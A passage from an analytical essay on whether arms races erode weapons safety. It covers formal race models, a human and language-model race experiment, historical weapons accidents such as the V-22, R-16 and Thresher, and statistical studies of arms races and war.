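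A hostile laggard may become more careful if it catches up, because it can then build a weapon as powerful as its old crude one with a much better understanding of how it might go wrong. In one illustration from Stafford and colleagues, the risk of disaster from a deployment attempt falls from 11 percent to 1 percent. A close race can therefore be safer than one in which a hostile laggard stays behind. The result reverses if there is less enmity or the crude version is less useful, because the laggard then waits while it is behind and deploys only once it has caught up.

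This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that a narrow gap is always more dangerous. The difference comes from how a state can win. In their model the highest score wins for certain, so a team that is far behind cannot catch up even by dropping every precaution. In the deploy-or-wait model an inferior weapon can still succeed, and more knowledge makes the same weapon safer. The second model seems closer to military AI, where a state with weaker algorithms could still gain from fielding a crude autonomous weapon. The American commission that expected Russia and China to test less than the United States was describing something like a frustrated laggard, though to fit the model, their crude systems would also need a real chance of winning them an advantage.

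A leader may respond to such a laggard by hurrying too, to win before the other side causes a disaster. That motive disappears if an accident harms mainly the state that deployed the weapon. Stafford and colleagues also analyzed this case, which is closer to an ordinary weapons accident, and their main results held.

The same model shows how a safety improvement can increase the overall danger through risk compensation, which means taking more risks because each one has become less dangerous. Suppose a navy uses an autonomous system ten times a year, with a 2 percent chance of a serious mistake each time. It can expect two serious mistakes every ten years. If engineers halve the chance to 1 percent and the navy, reassured, starts using the system thirty times a year, it can expect three serious mistakes every ten years.

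Rivalry strengthens this effect, because one state's bolder choice puts pressure on the other. In an example with enmity set at 0.3, the weaker, well-understood version of the technology carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. While the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys it until it knows enough to use it safely. If engineers bring that risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy the most powerful version available to them at every stage of the race, and the overall chance of disaster jumps. Further improvements reduce the danger, because the states are already deploying the most powerful version they have.

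Hostile rivals are more likely to be using the riskiest version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that where states are holding back, it would sometimes be better to share safety research only once it greatly reduces the risk. They worry that partial progress could persuade governments to field autonomous weapons they have so far withheld for fear of mistakes. That is plausible, but the thresholds of 17 and 20 percent come from illustrative numbers. Nobody has measured the equivalent thresholds for a real weapon, so the model is not a reason to withhold any particular safety improvement.

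### What rivals know about each other

Governments that cannot see a rival's algorithms may assume the worst, as the previous section described, but Armstrong and colleagues found that better information often increases the danger. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams, depending on what the teams know before they choose their safety levels.

| Enmity | Capabilities spread between | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows both |
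|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 and 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 and 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When capability varies more widely, skill matters more and cutting corners matters less, so the risks are lower in the rows where capability goes up to 2. The race is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because a team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little idea what a shortcut would gain it. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they also know their rival's, any two closely matched teams will cut corners, however capable they are.

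Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed this result by adding luck. In their model, a better score makes winning more likely but not certain, and the size of the advantage depends on what they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77 percent when it is 6 and 98 percent when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

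States take fewer risks when the race is less decisive, because they gain less from a shortcut. Openness about capabilities also becomes more attractive relative to secrecy. States that learn how they compare may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut their precautions sharply. In a decisive race, the added danger when rivals are close outweighs the added safety when they are far apart, but this reverses as luck becomes more important. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6 and less dangerous when it is below 6.

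Most military AI probably belongs at the less decisive end. Armed forces take years to learn to use a technology, and a small lead in software is only one of many things that decide a war. If so, greater openness between rivals would tend to make them safer. But officials convinced that "speed wins" believe the race is highly decisive, so in this model they would cut corners even if they were wrong.

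In the basic model, only the winner deploys its technology and can cause a disaster, but rival armed forces will usually both field their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore also modeled a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk, and both states became less careful. Each state bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions, while some of the benefit depends on what the other does. Suppose neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, enmity is 0.9, and both states' precautions count equally. Each then chooses a safety level 45 percent lower than it would if only the winner's precautions counted, unless that level was already at the maximum.

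There is little historical evidence for these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but it is little evidence about safety, because the missile counts don't show whether the builders tested them less.

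### An experiment with paired players

Experiments can test whether people respond to a race as the models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on 172 pairs of people recruited online. The players in each pair ran imaginary companies competing in a technology race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately.

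A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the average length was about nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices the player had made, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

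The table gives a player's expected earnings over nine rounds if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player and opponent | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and two players who both choose it earn slightly more than two careful players. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs resemble those in the trust game, because a player facing a careful opponent does best by being careful too. But players could switch between rounds, and one Unsafe choice was enough to break a tie. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against an opponent who never responded, could expect about 99 units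 even at the highest risk level. This temptation may help explain why the maximum risk made less difference than the researchers expected.

The experiment tested two main predictions registered before data collection: that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict how often they chose it. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their behaviour in the race.

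The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. These players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for nationality and other personal characteristics. The players may still have cared about risk, but the experiment is poor evidence of how much they did.

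After their predictions failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses, which produced the more interesting findings. In the clearest of these, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, after accounting for the player's own last move and position in the race. This would be expected if people match a rival's shortcuts, but it could also arise partly because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han used a model that allowed for such differences, the association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

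The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048 when the analysis adjusted for each player's first move and 0.113 when it did not. A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly require it to be below 0.05. In a simpler analysis of all situations together, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, which is not surprising because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

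Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. It reproduced the broad pattern of the results, but only when it included a lot of random behaviour. With less randomness, it predicted close to 100 percent Unsafe play at the two lower risk levels and about 2 percent at the highest, far from what people did.

The experiment also could not show that competition made anyone less safe, because every player had a rival and there were no solo players for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they varied only the private risk and held the competition constant. Their results concern how people behave once a race is under way, a narrower question than whether a race lowers standards.

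### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a team that included both of these researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the game. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

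People and Claude Opus 5 differed more than the averages suggest. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns, each followed by some of the people. All of the Claude Opus 5 sequences fell into only two patterns, and in both, each player chose Safe in the first round. Another copy of the same model is therefore a poor substitute for another person, and a hundred simulated races between copies may provide little more information than a few.

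The opponent's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, while the player's position in the race best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano also played in races of three, four and five companies, where it chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time. Armstrong and colleagues predict a steady rise as competitors join, which these results do not show. However, the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is not a clean test of their prediction.

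Instructions also had a large effect on the models. The researchers told some models that their company's chief executive was very cautious and others that the executive welcomed risk. Going from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitude to risk had made almost no difference.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the main comparison, so models that rarely chose Unsafe may have been responding to the word "Safe" more than weighing the risks.

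Language models' recommendations differ just as sharply when the game is explicitly military. In one prisoner's dilemma from Cobben and colleagues, the model advises a defence minister who must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended acceleration. Across all 490 of the study's prisoner's dilemmas, most of which were not about weapons, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent.

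Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated less often in the trust games (70 percent of the time), even though cooperation is easier to justify there by self-interest. This suggests that it was not simply working out the best response to the payoffs. Such results are of little use for predicting what ministers will do, but they matter more if ministers start asking language models for advice, because the choice of model, or one sentence in its instructions, could then change the recommendation.

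### From online players to defence ministries

The participants in the experiment were individuals playing for about £2 in a game about companies. In a defence ministry, one office may want a weapon quickly while another has to test it, and decisions take months or years. The experiment cannot show whether these differences would make a ministry more careful than a single player or, if nobody feels responsible for the result, less careful.

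Some of the game's rules differ from the conditions of real military competition. A player who lost the race never suffered a setback, no matter how many Unsafe choices they had made. An armed force that is losing a war still suffers from its unreliable weapons, perhaps more than a winning one does, so real militaries have a reason for caution that the players lacked. But a setback in the game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, while civilians and foreign states share the harm from a failed weapon. The players therefore had less reason than a defense ministry to neglect safety at other people's expense, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time.

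The players also had much better information than ministries do. After each round, the screen showed them whether their opponent had been Safe or Unsafe. A ministry may see a rival's new drone at a parade or on a battlefield, but it rarely sees the test reports. If ministries match their rivals' shortcuts, as the players seemed to, they will have to guess what those shortcuts are. They may take a quick deployment as proof of poor testing when the rival simply worked faster, and lower their own standards in response to a shortcut the rival never took.

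The experiment gives a reason to doubt that warnings about risk will be enough. Raising the maximum chance of losing everything from 60 to 90 percent had no visible effect on the players, but a rival's last move seemed to influence them. If officials behave similarly, news that a rival has fielded a system may influence them more than an engineer's estimate of how often their own will fail. This is only a hypothesis, but a weapons programme's records could support or undermine it if they showed which tests officials planned, which they dropped, and whether they dropped them after news about a rival or because money and time were running out.

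## Weapons programmes where haste cut safety, and where safety held

Investigators of past weapons programmes have sometimes recorded which tests officials dropped and why. None of the programmes below depended on modern AI, but their managers had to choose between meeting a deadline and keeping a safeguard. In several cases there is enough evidence to tell whether the deadline came from competition with a foreign rival or from a domestic schedule.

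### When the schedule slips, testing shrinks

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001), a letter from the US Congress's audit office to the defence secretary, describes how the V-22 Osprey programme dropped flight tests. Development flight tests began in February 1997 and immediately fell behind schedule. To recover time and money, the programme cut one set of tests, on how the aircraft handled in flight, from 103 conditions to 49. Crews then flew only 33. The 16 they missed were at speeds of 0, 40 and 80 knots with a heavily loaded aircraft.

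Only some of the 103 were tests of vortex ring state, the airflow condition behind the April 2000 crash. Scharre's account, which came through press reports, treats all of them as tests of it. A helicopter that descends fast with little forward speed can sink into the turbulent air below its own rotor and lose lift. The V-22 has a rotor at each wingtip, and if one loses lift before the other, the aircraft rolls over. On 8 April 2000 this happened to a V-22 near the ground at Marana, Arizona, and all 19 Marines aboard died.

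The manufacturers and the Marine Corps had a reasonable defence. Lewis reported for FlightGlobal that investigators blamed pilot error because the aircraft was descending far faster than the manual's limit of 800 feet per minute at low speed. But Navy evaluators quoted by GAO found that the manual did not warn pilots strongly enough, because tests at high descent rates were incomplete. The flight simulator did not reproduce the loss of control either. The Pentagon's chief operational tester wrote that officials had known vortex ring state was possible but had not expected the roll. The pilots therefore exceeded the limit without knowing what could happen. The missing test flights might not have revealed the roll, but they would have covered the low speeds at which it occurs.

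The V-22 crashed during operational testing, which it had entered with waivers. The programme had requested 21, one of them because the aircraft broke down and gave false alarms too often to meet the entry standard. Skipping developmental tests had therefore shifted the danger to the Marines in the operational trials.

The pressure on the V-22 programme came from Washington, where defence secretary Dick Cheney had tried to cancel it around 1990. No rival was building a similar aircraft. GAO found that a failed test could make any programme look like a candidate for cuts, so managers had a reason to put off difficult tests. In December 2000 a second V-22 crashed after a hydraulic line wore through and the flight-control software responded wrongly, according to FlightGlobal. V-22s did not fly again until May 2002, under a plan that allowed each block of tests to start only when the previous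 one was complete.

The F-35 fighter had a similar problem. According to GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2007), the first F-35 flew in December 2006 and low-rate production was due to begin in 2007. That aircraft lacked both working combat systems and the redesign that had reduced the F-35's weight. An aircraft built to the production design was not due to fly until May 2008. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of procurement, said in 2012 that starting production years before the first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice", as reported in Breaking Defense's *F-35 Production Move Was ‘Acquisition Malpractice’* (2012). This is the best-known statement about the problem, and Scharre repeats it. Its timing is slightly wrong, though Kendall may have meant the first flight of an aircraft built to the production design.

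Even with the dates corrected, the department started production after very little testing. The F-35 would have flown about 30 test hours by then, less than 1 percent of the planned total. The F-22, an earlier fighter that also had delays and rising costs, had flown about 1,300 hours, or 20 percent, at the same stage. The F-35 programme had let its early milestones slip by months but kept the end of development in 2013, which left less time for testing. GAO recommended building no more than 24 aircraft a year until each of the three versions had shown that it flew properly. The department rejected the limit, though it had already cut its planned purchases during flight testing by about 35 percent. Two years later, GAO calculated that an accelerated plan could commit $57 billion to 360 aircraft before flight testing was finished.

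Kendall said department officials had made "optimistic predictions" that design tools and simulations would spare them from discovering problems in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Time magazine argued that no threat justified the rush and that the real problem was the age of the aircraft the F-35 would replace. There was indeed little foreign pressure, since Russia's and China's first stealth fighters did not fly until 2010 and 2011.

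The F-35's early production led mainly to expensive changes and unavailable aircraft, not to deaths on the scale of the V-22's. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 44 percent of the time, and all of them 25 percent of the time. Shortages of spare parts and slow repairs explain much of this, but Air Force officials said that the programme had also accepted new jets that were not ready for missions because their software was late. In June 2026 the newest jets still could not fly in combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. A jet that stays on the ground endangers few people, so these figures are stronger evidence of lost reliability than of lost safety.

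### Soviet deadlines

Foreign rivalry and a domestic deadline both contributed to the Soviet Union's worst rocket accident. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the country's strategic missile forces, wanted the new R-16 missile as an answer to the American Atlas. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010), drawing on a history by the rocket designer Boris Chertok, reports that the first launch was planned for July 1961. Nedelin moved it to before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

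RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened at the launch site in Tyuratam, now Baikonur. Crews fuelled the missile on 23 October. Everyone without an essential job was then supposed to leave the pad, but Nedelin stayed, along with chief designer Mikhail Yangel and about 150 others. The officers responsible for the rule were Nedelin's subordinates and felt unable to enforce it. Fuel was leaking at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable.

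A faulty control panel then burst the wrong set of membranes, the seals that kept propellant out of the engine lines. The propellant was so corrosive that the missile could now stay fuelled for only two days. Nobody had written a procedure for draining it, and draining would have left the missile unfit for another launch attempt. The head of the test range later said his team proposed draining it anyway and was refused. By some accounts, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance for such things in a nuclear war.

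On 24 October, technicians repaired and tested the fuelled missile at the same time, while Nedelin sat within 20 metres of it. The Kremlin had called him at least twice that day to ask when it would fly. After one series of tests, the crew left a switch that controlled the order of onboard operations in the wrong position, and they connected the missile's batteries before anyone noticed. When someone in the bunker reset the switch, it passed through the setting that ignited the second-stage engine, and the flame burned into the full fuel tank below.

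About 250 people were around the missile. RussianSpaceWeb counts 92 dead, including Nedelin, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. A government commission blamed a flaw in the control system and managers who had been too confident to analyse their decisions properly. It recommended more tests and better safety measures, but also wanted the pad repaired within 15 days so launches could resume in November. The R-16 finally flew on 2 February 1961, still five months ahead of the original date.

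Rivalry explains why the Soviet Union wanted the missile soon. It was far behind in long-range missiles, like the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. But 7 November mattered because of the anniversary, not because of any American plan. Without the anniversary, Nedelin could have drained the missile and waited for another one, which would have taken a few weeks. If he did invoke nuclear war to refuse that delay, he was justifying a peacetime launch with an argument meant for wartime.

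Foreign rivalry probably mattered more in the case of K-19, the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles. The shipyard completed it in November 1960, the month the first American submarine with Polaris missiles went on patrol. K-19's captain, Nikolai Zateyev, later described poor workmanship and constant pressure to finish. Its reactors had no permanent backup cooling system.

On 4 July 1961, in the North Atlantic, one of K-19's reactors lost its coolant through a leak. To stop it from overheating further, crew members entered the reactor compartment and welded together a makeshift cooling line. It worked, but eight of them died of radiation sickness within about three weeks. Some accounts blame the leak on careless welding, and others on an unreported pressure test that overstrained the pipes. Both explanations trace the fault to the shipyard, but much of the evidence comes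 from survivors' memoirs published some thirty years later, so the link between haste and the leak is less certain than at Tyuratam.

### American submarines before and after Thresher

The US Navy was also in a hurry, and brought Polaris forward by several years after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. To save time, builders inserted a missile section into an attack submarine already under construction. Yet no American submarine had a reactor accident like K-19's. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme for more than three decades, controlled the design of the reactors, inspected the companies that built them and personally interviewed the officers who would operate them. He also held a post in the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so he did not answer only to admirals who wanted submarines quickly.

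The Navy was less strict about the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963, USS Thresher sank during a deep dive off New England after nine months in a shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, which caused an electrical fault and shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the air lines needed to empty the ballast tanks and surface. A later analysis of underwater sound recordings disputes that flooding came first.

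Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2003 that the submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, he said, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, but only as far as they could without delaying the ship. Of those, 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were similar, Thresher went to sea with about 400 bad joints. The Cold War gave the Navy a general reason to want its submarines back quickly, but no particular Soviet move is known to have set the shipyard's schedule.

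Rickover told Congress that the submarine's loss was a consequence of the "philosophy of design, construction and inspection" in naval shipbuilding. His own rules may also have contributed. They required the crew to cut off the steam after a reactor shutdown to protect the reactor, which left the submarine without main propulsion when it needed to climb. The Navy later changed the procedure.

In December 1963 the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a certification programme deliberately limited to keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if water gets in. For every part that serves this purpose, the builder must keep objective evidence that it meets the standard, such as a test result or a record of the material used. One office manages cost and schedule, another sets the technical rules, and a third checks compliance, so the manager who needs the submarine by a certain date cannot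 waive a rule alone. The Navy also restricted how deep its existing submarines could dive until they were certified, giving up some military performance at the height of its competition with the Soviet Union.

According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy had postponed much of the work needed for certification so that the submarine would stay available for operations. Nobody has established why it sank, so it is not clear that certification would have saved it.

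The comparison with 1915 also makes the programme look better than it is, because many of the boats lost early on were primitive. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost three submarines, including Thresher. Still, it has not lost a certified submarine in the six decades since, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* credits strict procedures such as SUBSAFE for the submarine force's very low accident rate. The system does not stop all fraud. For about three decades, until 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines.

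The Soviet and later Russian submarine force had a much higher accident rate than the US force, according to Scharre. Both navies faced the same rivalry, so rivalry alone cannot explain the difference. But the United States was richer and mostly ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a leader with a comfortable margin can take more safety precautions.

Openness probably also helped. The loss of Thresher was public, and Congress held hearings on it. After the R-16 explosion, Soviet officials announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and told other families to say the same of their relatives. The official press did not report the truth until 1989. The secrecy made it harder for engineers elsewhere in the Soviet Union to learn from the accident.

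The V-22 suggests that wealth and openness are not enough to protect safety. Its managers worked in a rich democracy, overseen by congressional auditors, and still cut their tests. Unlike the V-22 and the R-16, SUBSAFE had someone who could stop the work and did not depend on the person in a hurry. There are too few cases to prove that this made the difference, but it fits them better than the strength of the foreign rival does.

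### Nuclear weapons that had to be both ready and safe

Nuclear weapons designers speak of an "always/never" problem. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never explode otherwise. Measures that serve one aim can harm the other. The first Polaris warheads, for instance, contained a mechanical safety device that could jam. In 1966 officials thought that about three quarters of one version were defective.

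The US Air Force feared that a surprise Soviet missile attack could destroy its bombers on the ground, so it kept some in the air at all times with their weapons aboard. On 24 January 1961 one of these aircraft, a B-52, broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three of its eight crew members died. One bomb came down by parachute and went through most of the steps needed to explode. In 1969 Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the mechanisms in such bombs, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

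Most of the other safeguards had worked as designed. They were meant to release when a bomb fell from an aircraft, so this bomb's accidental fall released them just as an attack would have. Sandia's engineers later developed stronger electrical protections, but the first bombs with them entered service only in 1977, and bombers on ground alert carried an older missile without them until 1990. Cost and competing priorities probably explain much of that delay, since officials could have improved the weapons without taking all of them out of service at once.

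The Air Force continued its armed airborne alert after the Goldsboro crash and ended it only in 1968, after two more crashes had scattered radioactive material in Spain and Greenland. The accidents made the risk obvious, but the flights were also easier to give up by then because missiles in silos and submarines gave the United States other ways to survive a surprise attack.

Code locks addressed a different danger, unauthorised use, and would not have helped at Goldsboro. In late 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft and guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. A crew could not arm a locked weapon without a code from higher command.

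Many officers disliked code locks on nuclear weapons because a lock might jam or the code might not arrive in time, and some saw the locks as a sign that civilians did not trust them. Stafford and colleagues treat the locks as one of several choices between military advantage and shared safety. Another was President Eisenhower's earlier decision to let commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. Eisenhower knew this made it more likely that "something foolish down the chain of command" would start a nuclear war.

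Resistance to the locks continued after the order. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that entering them would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. For decades the Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles because it could not be sure of reaching a submerged crew. In 1997 it began to keep a key needed for launch in a safe on each submarine, and the crew must receive the combination from outside.

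Locks also made it easier to send more weapons abroad, because they gave Congress less reason to worry about who could use them and less reason to object. During the 1960s the number of American warheads in Europe more than doubled, to about 7,000. The increase may be an example of risk compensation, though NATO wanted many of those weapons anyway.

Kennedy's officials saw that an unauthorised Soviet launch would endanger Americans as much as an American one would, so it was in their interest for Moscow to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly in the hope that Soviet officials would notice. This carried little risk, since he described only the general idea and revealed nothing about how to defeat an American lock. There is much less public evidence that the United States gave Moscow an actual design, or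 that the speech changed how Soviet engineers protected their weapons, so accounts that say Washington shared its locks go beyond what is documented. The two navies later found a similar common interest in avoiding collisions, the subject of their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

### What accident histories leave out

Historians write about these programmes because something went wrong. Suppose 100 weapons programmes all run under pressure to finish early, and five have fatal accidents. Someone who studies only those five will find schedule pressure every time and may conclude that it causes fatal accidents, because no one has written about the other 95, which were under the same pressure but had no fatal accidents.

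Some weapons developed in haste worked. In early 1991, during the Gulf War, American engineers took about four weeks to develop a bomb for destroying deep Iraqi bunkers, making it partly from old artillery barrels. The Air Force dropped two in combat after very few tests and later bought more. If one had exploded under its aircraft, the bomb would probably now be a standard example of the dangers of wartime haste. Polaris also arrived years ahead of schedule, and although its warheads had serious faults, the submarines did not suffer a disaster.

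Selection can hide failures as well. The Soviet Union kept the R-16 explosion secret for almost three decades, and other accidents may still be secret. A defect can also stay unknown because the weapon is never used in the conditions that would expose it. Almost everyone would notice if an air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003, but a weapon that would fail in a war may sit in storage until it is scrapped. The defective Polaris warheads are known only because their makers took some apart.

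The cases are therefore good evidence that haste can remove a safeguard and that people can die as a result, but not of how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need to compare the tests planned with the tests run for every programme in a given period, including the uneventful ones. Statistical studies of arms races mostly measure spending, weapons and wars instead.

GAO comes closer, because it had reviewed many American weapons programmes before it wrote about the V-22. It found that late or incomplete testing was widespread, and it blamed the way the Defense Department funded and judged its programmes. It reached that conclusion in 2001, a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, when the United States had no close military rival.

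## What statistical studies of arms races and regulatory competition show

Accident histories leave out the programmes in which nothing went wrong. Political scientists who study arms races have tried to avoid this omission by counting disputes that ended peacefully as well as those that became wars. Other researchers have asked whether countries that compete for factories or shipping weaken their rules. These researchers were not studying weapons safety, but they dealt with the closely related problem of telling whether rivals are responding to each other or only appear to be.

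### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His model of an arms race has two equations, in which *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to its rival's arms, so *k* measures how strongly it responds to a threat. Richardson called *ax* fatigue, meaning the burden of the arms the country already has. The term *g* stands for grievance, meaning any hostility or ambition that would lead the country to arm even if its rival had no weapons. The second equation describes the rival in the same way.

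Suppose two rival countries each have weapons worth $50 billion. Every year, each country adds weapons worth 20 percent of its rival's stock, gives up 30 percent of its own because of the cost, and adds another $10 billion out of grievance. In the first year, each stock grows by 10 − 15 + 10, or $5 billion. Growth slows as the burden increases, and stops when both stocks reach $100 billion. Now suppose the countries react twice as strongly to each other, adding 40 percent of the rival's stock. Each stock then grows by $15 billion a year at $50 billion and by $20 billion a year at $100 billion, and the growth never stops.

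The race settles if the product of the two fatigue terms, *ab*, is greater than the product of the two reaction terms, *kl*. One country that reacts weakly can therefore be enough to prevent a runaway race. For example, if the first country reacts at 40 percent and the second at only 10 percent, their stocks settle at $140 billion and $80 billion.

Slow reactions can upset this balance. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) calculated how late governments can react before a stable race becomes unstable, and found that an earlier estimate was three times too high. Their formula gives a limit of about 3.1 years for the first example. With longer delays, the country that is behind keeps building after it has caught up, and the two countries take turns leading by growing margins.

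However, that result depends on the odd assumption that each government reacts late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. A finance ministry surely knows its own costs first. If only the reaction to the rival were late, arms levels in the example would settle no matter how long the delay.

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the accelerating growth in spending as support. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that very different causes can produce the same curve. Spending would also accelerate if each country's arms industry had growing influence at home, or if both countries were arming against a third. Similarly, two militaries that cut their tests in the same year may not be reacting to each other, since each may have had its own deadline.

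Most reviews of the research have found little evidence that equations like Richardson's fit real military spending over time. They seemed to fit India and Pakistan better between 1962 and 1997, but that fit seems to have ended at about the time both became nuclear powers. Smith notes that Richardson himself said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so he may not have expected them to match actual spending closely.

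### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations do not model the decision to go to war, so the link between arming and fighting needs separate evidence. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing, multiplied the two rates, and counted a high result as an arms race. Disputes that followed an arms race nearly always became wars, and the others hardly ever did.

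Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this and got a much weaker result. One problem was that the index multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so a build-up by one side could count as an arms race. If one country's spending grows by 30 percent and the other's by an ordinary 4 percent, the product is 120, which is higher than the 100 produced by two countries that both grow by 10 percent.

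A bigger problem was that Wallace split each world war into pairs of countries, so a war of three states against three could count as nine wars. He also included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over. Diehl's recount removed most of the difference between disputes with and without an arms race, and the rest could easily have been due to chance.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a significant link between arms races and escalation every time, even without the contested pairs from the world wars. The table includes her count using Diehl's measure and a larger set of disputes.

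| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, became wars | Other disputes | Of these, became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |

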